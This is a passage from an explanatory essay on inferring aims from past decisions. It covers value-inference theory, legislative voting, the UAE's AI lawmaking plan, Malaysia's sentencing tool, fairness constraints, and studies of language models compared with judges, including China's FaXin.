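All five explanations fit the ranking perfectly. The first three are among the simplest possible, because a program that already contains the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce them. The fourth, which most people would find reasonable, is more complex because it also has to specify the official's biases in detail. The fifth is about as simple as the fourth, since it only adds two minus signs. Choosing by simplicity therefore favours the first three explanations, which are absurd, over the reasonable one,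 and gives no way to distinguish a reasonable aim from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are simple, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is complicated. Part of their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that psychologists discovered many biases only recently.

### Modelling mistakes

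Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He writes that nobody knows a general way to work out what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any possible series of observations.

Christiano's reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates that person. To do better, an AI system also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, so he calls this model of errors "the main affair". Training for accuracy won't produce it, because a system predicts behaviour better when it reproduces the mistakes. He thinks simple assumptions about error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or setting good policies.

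PROGRESA is a policy with two advantages for inferring what officials valued, and few laws have both. Ranking households for one nearly uniform payment is a narrow task, and a trial had measured the effects.

One reply comes from Armstrong and Mindermann themselves, who point out that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a few of them might be enough to infer the rest. The PROGRESA study makes several, including that every household's welfare weight is positive and that officials' errors are random. These exclude an official who wants to increase poverty and always fails.

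Another reply is to model particular kinds of error. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer people's goals, even from actions that fail, by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Goal inference therefore doesn't require perfect rationality, but the assumption about how people plan still has to be right.

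Researchers can also ask people what they want, as Björkegren and colleagues did in their survey and as Hammond and Adelman did in Denver's dispute over police bullets. Answers contain errors too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change them. But an official who says "I thought the money would help these children most" separates a belief from an aim, which researchers cannot do from the ranking alone. Where preferences remain unclear, a reader of Christiano's essay suggests preserving people's ability to choose for themselves. For a government, that could mean leaving the decision to elected representatives.

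### What a legislator's vote records

Representatives' past votes are an even less direct record of aims than an official's ranking, because a law usually has no single author and members vote strategically. Suppose a three-member legislature considers two projects, with these net benefits for each member's district.

| Project | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
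| Bridge | +5 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Harbour | −2 | +5 | −4 | −1 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | −8 | −2 |

If members vote for their own districts' interests, each project loses by two votes to one. But if members 1 and 2 agree to support each other's projects, both pass. A decision model learns that member 1 votes for harbours. A method that treats the legislature as a single planner, with equal weights on the first two districts, infers that the planner values district 3 at less than three-quarters of either. This is because 3 + 3 exceeds 8w only if w is below 0.75. But the projects passed because of a bargain that left out member 3, which doesn't require anyone to value district 3 less.

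Enacted laws also depend on who controls the agenda. Suppose a government spends 20 million on schools, the middle member of the legislature wants 50 million, and the committee chair who decides what reaches the floor wants 80 million. If members vote for whichever amount is closer to their own preference, the chair can propose 79 million and win, because the middle member prefers 79 million to 20 million. A majority would have preferred 50 million to 79 million, but that vote never takes place, so a model trained on enacted laws learns the chair's proposal.

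Party discipline also affects votes. A member who votes with the party may agree with the bill, or may want a committee seat or the leadership's help at the next election. Because the vote is the same either way, a model can predict it well without learning anything about what the member values. If the party changes its rules or leaders, the predictions may fail even though the member's views haven't changed.

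### Language models and roll-call votes

Researchers now use language models to study roll calls, which are votes where a parliament records each member's choice. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) has models vote as particular members. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) uses language models to estimate Swiss politicians' ideology.

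As with the St George's program, a high rate of agreement can mean little. If 95 per cent of members vote with their party, a rule that always predicts the party's position is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about every rebel. Researchers therefore need to compare a language model with this rule and report separately how often the model identifies the rebels.

Votes on new issues are harder to predict. A standard statistical model places each member on a scale, such as left to right, and uses the votes on a bill to estimate how support for it varies along that scale. Before the vote, the model has to estimate this from the bill's text or sponsors. If the legislature has never considered the issue, there may be no similar texts, and the parties may not yet have taken sides. A language model draws on more information about the world, but its training text may include news reports of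 how members voted on older bills, so only votes held after that text was collected test its ability to predict.

A language model may also have political leanings of its own. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) prompted models to vote as members of the US House of Representatives on legislation from 1,221 floor votes, without specifying which member to imitate. Compared with real legislators, the models were moderate on partisan issues but liberal on civil rights and social justice. If a model has too little information about a member, its predictions could reflect these leanings rather than the member's.

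The study left out committee and procedural votes because it is hard to give a model enough context to vote on them consistently. Leaders control the agenda through those votes, so a model tested only on floor votes could miss much of how a legislature makes law.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan to draft laws with AI

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write new laws and revise old ones. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that the cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project. The system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings and government procedures, track how laws affect the economy and society, and recommend changes. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports a target of making lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In May, the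 government presented the plan to more than 120 federal and local leaders, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025).

The system was still in development in November 2026. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary general, said the government hoped to offer it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027 (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). The system would use laws, rulings, services and public opinion to find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review.

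These sources can conflict. Existing laws and rulings are past decisions, measured effects are outcomes, and public opinion records what people say they want. A draft that follows old laws closely will preserve their aims and mistakes. Drafting a law to improve outcomes requires a definition of "better". Al Hammadi said that governments should judge laws by their effect on people's quality of life. Someone must still decide how much each group's quality of life counts and how to trade health against income.

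A UAE federal decree-law bars AI systems from taking over public authorities' decision-making powers and requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Reviewers can check a draft law's wording more easily than the values behind it. If the law hands out a benefit and a pilot has measured who gains from it, reviewers could use Björkegren and colleagues' method to estimate those values before the law takes effect.

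## Sentencing models, from Malaysian courts to language models

Judges have several aims when sentencing offenders, and no later event shows whether a sentence was right, so courts that want software to recommend sentences have mostly trained it on past ones. The older systems are decision models fitted to a court's own files, while the newer ones are language models trained on court judgments and a vast amount of other text.

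### Malaysia's sentencing tool

On 19 February 2020 Jessica Ombou Kakayun, a magistrate in the Malaysian state of Sabah, became the first judge in the country to use AI in sentencing. Two men had pleaded guilty to possessing methamphetamine. She entered each man's age, occupation, marital status and previous convictions, and the weight of the drug, into the AI tool, according to SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders*. The tool recommended nine months in jail for Christopher Divineson Moinol, who had 0.16 grams, and she imposed that sentence. It recommended ten months for Denis Modili, who had 0.01 grams, but she imposed 12, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

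Modili had a sixteenth as much of the drug as the other man but got the longer recommendation. His record may explain this, since he was already serving another sentence, but he was also 17 years older, and his job or marital status may have counted too. The recommended number of months doesn't show which of these facts led to it.

The company Sarawak Information Systems built the tool with the judiciary for use in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak. The two states' chief judge, David Wong, told SoyaCincau (2020) that the aim was more consistent sentences. The company used sentences from 2014 to 2019, a dataset that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, considered rather small. The company also removed race from the inputs. Khazanah called such measures valuable but said they did not make the system perfect, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia*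 (2022). Occupation can still act as a proxy for race, and so can nationality, which Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) lists among the inputs of a later version.

Hamid Ismail, who defended both men, objected that the court should consider only the material before it. He feared the recommendation might affect the magistrate's thinking, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020), and announced an appeal on constitutional grounds. The High Court later reduced Modili's sentence without explaining why, so the appeal gave other courts no guidance on whether they may use such a tool.

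MalaysiaNow (2022) reports that Khazanah analysed cases involving rape or drug offences and found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of them. This figure is a poor measure of the tool's influence, because a judge can arrive at the recommended sentence independently or move towards it without adopting it. If Kakayun had first thought of giving Modili 18 months, the tool would have changed her decision a good deal, although she did not follow it. To measure its influence, a researcher would have to compare her sentences with those of judges who had not seen a recommendation.

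In July 2021 the judiciary began to introduce the system in Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live. The system still based its recommendations on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak. A judge in Kuala Lumpur who follows it therefore makes the country's sentences more consistent by adopting the sentencing habits of two states on Borneo. Judges in Kuala Lumpur haven't always followed it. In a 2021 assault case, a magistrate there imposed a fine of 1,800 ringgit, although the tool had recommended 800 to 1,000. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan, a city in Sabah, upheld a ten-month sentence that matched the tool's recommendation, holding that the magistrate had correctly applied the principles of sentencing.

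### When the average is a sentence that nobody received

Most of the examples so far have been yes-or-no decisions, where a decision model learns the share of officials who said yes. A prison sentence is a number of months, so the best prediction under squared loss is the mean of past sentences for similar files, which can be unlike any of them.

Suppose ten people have the same recorded facts. Nine got six months in prison, and one, who had done something worse that the file doesn't record, got 60. The mean is 11.4 months, almost twice what nine of the ten received. If judges gave everyone the mean, total time in prison would stay the same, but much of it would move from the worst offender to the other nine. If a developer measured error by the absolute difference instead of its square, the model would predict the median, six months. Giving everyone six months, including the worst offender,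 would cut total prison time by almost half.

The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* describes software in some Chinese courts that shows judges the average sentence in similar past cases. In a drunk-driving case, the judge first selects facts such as the blood alcohol level and the cost of the damage. Judges would learn more from seeing the full distribution of past sentences, including whether a few harsh ones had raised the average.

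### An average judge and a fair judge

An average sentence also contains any bias that the judges shared. Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, tried to measure this bias by training two models on the same decisions. Their "typical" judge is an ordinary decision model. Their "fair" judge must match the decisions as closely as it can while treating demographic groups equally in some defined sense.

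The study used records from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, on people charged with drug offences or theft. The models predicted whether a defendant got a reduced charge in a plea bargain, and whether a defendant went free before trial without having to pay bail. The study did not cover sentences, because the standard definitions of fairness apply to yes-or-no decisions. The inputs included age, charge, judge and the agency that made the arrest, but not race or gender.

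Write Ŷ for the model's decision, Y for the real one and A for the group. Sargent and Weber tried three constraints:

- demographic parity, where the model says yes equally often in each group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the same for both;
- equal opportunity, where this holds among people who really got a yes, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = 1) is the same;
- equalised odds, where it holds both among people who really got a yes and among people who really got a no.

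The table shows the gaps between groups, in percentage points, when a logistic regression predicted reduced charges in drug cases.

| Constraint on the model | Gap among everyone | Gap among those whose charge was really reduced | Gap among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the typical judge) | 6.8 | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Demographic parity | 0.2 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Equal opportunity | 3.6 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Equalised odds | 0.5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

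Demographic parity almost closed the first gap but made the second more than six times as large. Equal opportunity should have narrowed the second gap but tripled it, probably because a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new cases, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model. The measures do not always conflict, since every constraint narrowed all three gaps for release without payment in drug cases.

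More seriously, two of the three constraints, equal opportunity and equalised odds, treat the past decisions as correct. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have identical files, and judges release 60 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black defendants. A model that repeated every decision would reproduce this 20-point gap. It would still satisfy both constraints perfectly, because it would make no errors in either group when measured against the judges' decisions.

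Sargent and Weber nevertheless recommend equalised odds, combined with rebalancing the data, partly because sentencing guidelines should keep courts from punishing innocent people. But their data doesn't record who was innocent. A "false positive" here is someone who received a reduced charge from the model but not from the court. Demographic parity doesn't rely on past decisions, but it would require equal rates even if one group really faced more serious charges.

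The data don't determine which constraint is right. In this study, the two researchers chose the constraints and the groups. In a court, that choice would determine which differences between defendants may affect their treatment, and legislators normally decide that. The US Congress made such a choice in 1984, when it passed the Sentencing Reform Act to reduce disparities in federal sentences. Sargent and Weber offered their models as a way to find bias and did not measure how accurately either one predicts decisions.

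### Language models compared with judges

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including judgments, statutes, news and fiction. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and behave in approved ways, such as avoiding prejudiced remarks. Neither stage mainly trains the model to predict a judge's decision from a case file, so the model will not necessarily decide as judges do.

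*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, in one of four versions that varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse, as law students had in the same experiment. The judges' results are less certain than the model's because only about eight judges decided each version.

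Posner explained the difference in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Language models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If a judge is lenient because the defendant seems decent, the opinion will usually give a legal reason. In the terms of the bail example, sympathy is unrecorded information, and the written reasons help hide it. A decision model fitted to the outcomes could still pick up some of the effects of sympathy if recorded facts, such as age or family, made judges sympathetic.

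It is not obvious which is better. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges, and he and Saran suspect that experienced judges depart from rules for good reasons. But sympathy for an attractive defendant may also be a bias that legal rules exist to exclude, and the experiment had no correct answer to check either side against. A later test asked which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes.

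Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy, but it still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that Anthropic's Claude drafted and they edited, Posner and Saran suggest that this formalism is part of the model's architecture.

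Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that models' decisions were easier to change. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in all. When a legal rule conflicted with a just result, people balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and the rules when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

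A single sentence in the prompt could therefore change the models' decisions more than any fact of the case. The same was true of the language models that assessed mortgage applications, where an instruction to avoid bias closed the racial gap in approvals. To change a fitted model's standard, an agency has to retrain it or move its cut-off, and both leave a record. But a judge or court official can rewrite a prompt in a minute, and defendants may never learn its wording.

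A smaller study, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), compares the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. A sample this size can detect only large differences. If a model agreed with the human decision in 70 per cent of cases, the margin of error would be about seven points either way, or about 13 points for a subset of 50 cases. As at St George's, agreement would not show that the human decisions were good.

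### Changing one fact in a Chinese criminal case

The largest test of language models as sentencing judges uses the method Collier used in 1986. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They chose 65 kinds of fact that should make no difference to the sentence, and left out cases where the law does make one relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions.

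Even at temperature zero, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, changing an irrelevant fact changed the sentence more than 15 per cent of the time on average. This is compatible with Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary much less than people do, because a model can give nearly the same answer each time it sees a case and still react to a detail that should not matter. Hu and colleagues also asked for a number of months, which leaves more room for small changes than a choice between two outcomes.

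Many of these changes went in a consistent direction. Hu and colleagues tested 96 changes for each model at a 10 per cent significance threshold, so about ten should look significant by chance. At temperature zero, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in ten of 13 models, while the victim's age did in only one.

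The direction of these effects often matched what researchers have found in real courts. When a defendant's sex affected the sentence, women generally got shorter ones. When household registration did, defendants registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones, as they do from Chinese judges. This looks like bias inheritance. But some models also gave different sentences depending on sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention, so they must have learned that from other text or later training.

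An investigator who finds a bias in a fitted model can look for its source in one set of files. A language model's bias could come from judgments, from novels and online arguments, or from the people who rated the model's answers. A developer could test whether court records are the source by training the same model with and without them, but this would be expensive, and a court that buys a finished model can't do it.

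Hu and colleagues also found that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones showed more bias. They conclude that a model that learns judges' patterns also learns their biases. This is plausible, but they measure bias by counting statistically significant effects, and random variation makes such effects harder to detect. Suppose being poor adds 3 per cent to the sentence in two models. If the standard error of the estimate is 1 per cent for the steadier model and 2 per cent for the more erratic one, only the first effect counts as significant, although both are the same size. Hu and colleagues accept that randomness can mask bias. If the more accurate models were also steadier, this masking may explain part of the link between accuracy and measured bias.

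On average, none of the models came close to the real sentences. The typical error was 65 months, more than five years, and the average percentage error was 219 per cent. An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent, so the models must often have been far too harsh. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) reports that on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, models did very well at predicting sentences but much worse at citing or applying the relevant articles of law. The tests differ, so the results needn't conflict, but the LawBench results suggest that a model can learn what sentence usually follows certain facts without being able to apply the law behind it.

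Most of the models Hu and colleagues tested were small or medium-sized, and most did not reason at length before answering. Newer and larger models in their sample were no less biased, and neither was a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Models released since then may differ.

### Courts that use these systems

China has gone furthest in adopting sentencing software. A court in Zibo introduced it in 2006, and a 2023 report that Sprick cites found sentencing tools in 91 per cent of Chinese courts. In Jiangsu province, the high court's system predicts a sentence, compares it with the judge's and issues a warning if the two differ by more than a fixed amount.

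In November 2024 China's Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, FaXin. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that the system alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record counts towards the judge's performance review. This is close to the outlier review that Laqueur and Copus propose for parole boards, except that the judges know the recommendation and have a personal reason to follow it. In the yearly model of lock-in, that means a high weight on the prediction, so old sentencing standards would persist for longer. The paper adds that rulings shaped by the AI become its later training data.

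FaXin's training data include almost 160 million court decisions, along with a smaller set of cases that the court has selected and edited. Sprick writes that its marketing also promises a "correct political orientation". Training a language model to behave in approved ways can reduce prejudice, but it can also serve the interests of whoever decides what is approved. A judge who gets an alert cannot tell whether the recommendation reflects what other judges did or what the developers wanted.

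Officially, AI may only assist judges. A 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court says that AI must never replace a judge in making decisions, and the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that it should only assist, according to Caixin Global (2026). Heavy caseloads make this harder to ensure. Shenzhen's court built a system on language models in 2024. In 2025 its judges handled an average of 744 cases each, or about three every working day, which was about 50 per cent more than the year before, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). In Kunshan, a judge produced more than 70 per cent of a draft judgment in a property case with one click and called its reasoning and outcome "highly satisfactory", according to CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster.

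Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI in some way, Posner said in his lecture, but courts have tried to keep it out of the decision itself. In October 2025, New York's courts adopted a policy that forbids judges from using AI for decisions they have an ethical duty to make. West Virginia's judicial commission allows judges to use it for research but not to decide a case's outcome. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a district judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in an election case, and quoted a senator's view that AI must not be "a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026)).

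Research and decision are not always easy to separate, because the outcome of a case can depend on the meaning of a word. One federal appeals judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not affect the result. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for this kind of work in judges' chambers.

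### One model in many courts

Courts rely on judges making different mistakes. If trial judges and appeal judges each got 10 per cent of cases wrong, independently of each other, an appeal court that heard every case would catch nine in ten of the trial judges' errors. If both courts followed the same model, the appeal court would repeat every error. A defendant whom the model treated too harshly would also have no chance of finding a more lenient judge elsewhere.

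In China, Shenzhen built its system on the Supreme People's Court's model, and dozens more cities will now adopt it. Even in countries where courts choose their own software, they may come to rely on models from a few companies.

A shared model would also remove some of the evidence researchers use to find mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues could show that New York's bail judges misjudged risk only because some judges were stricter than others with similar defendants. If every judge followed one model, there would be no lenient judges to compare with strict ones.

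On the other hand, a single model is easier to test than thousands of judges, and its developer can correct an error everywhere at once. Anyone with access could repeat Hu and colleagues' test on it, and outsiders may be able to do so with the public version of FaXin, which offers legal advice. But Sprick found no information on how the court had tested the model, and Chinese litigants see only the final judgment, not the recommendation behind it.
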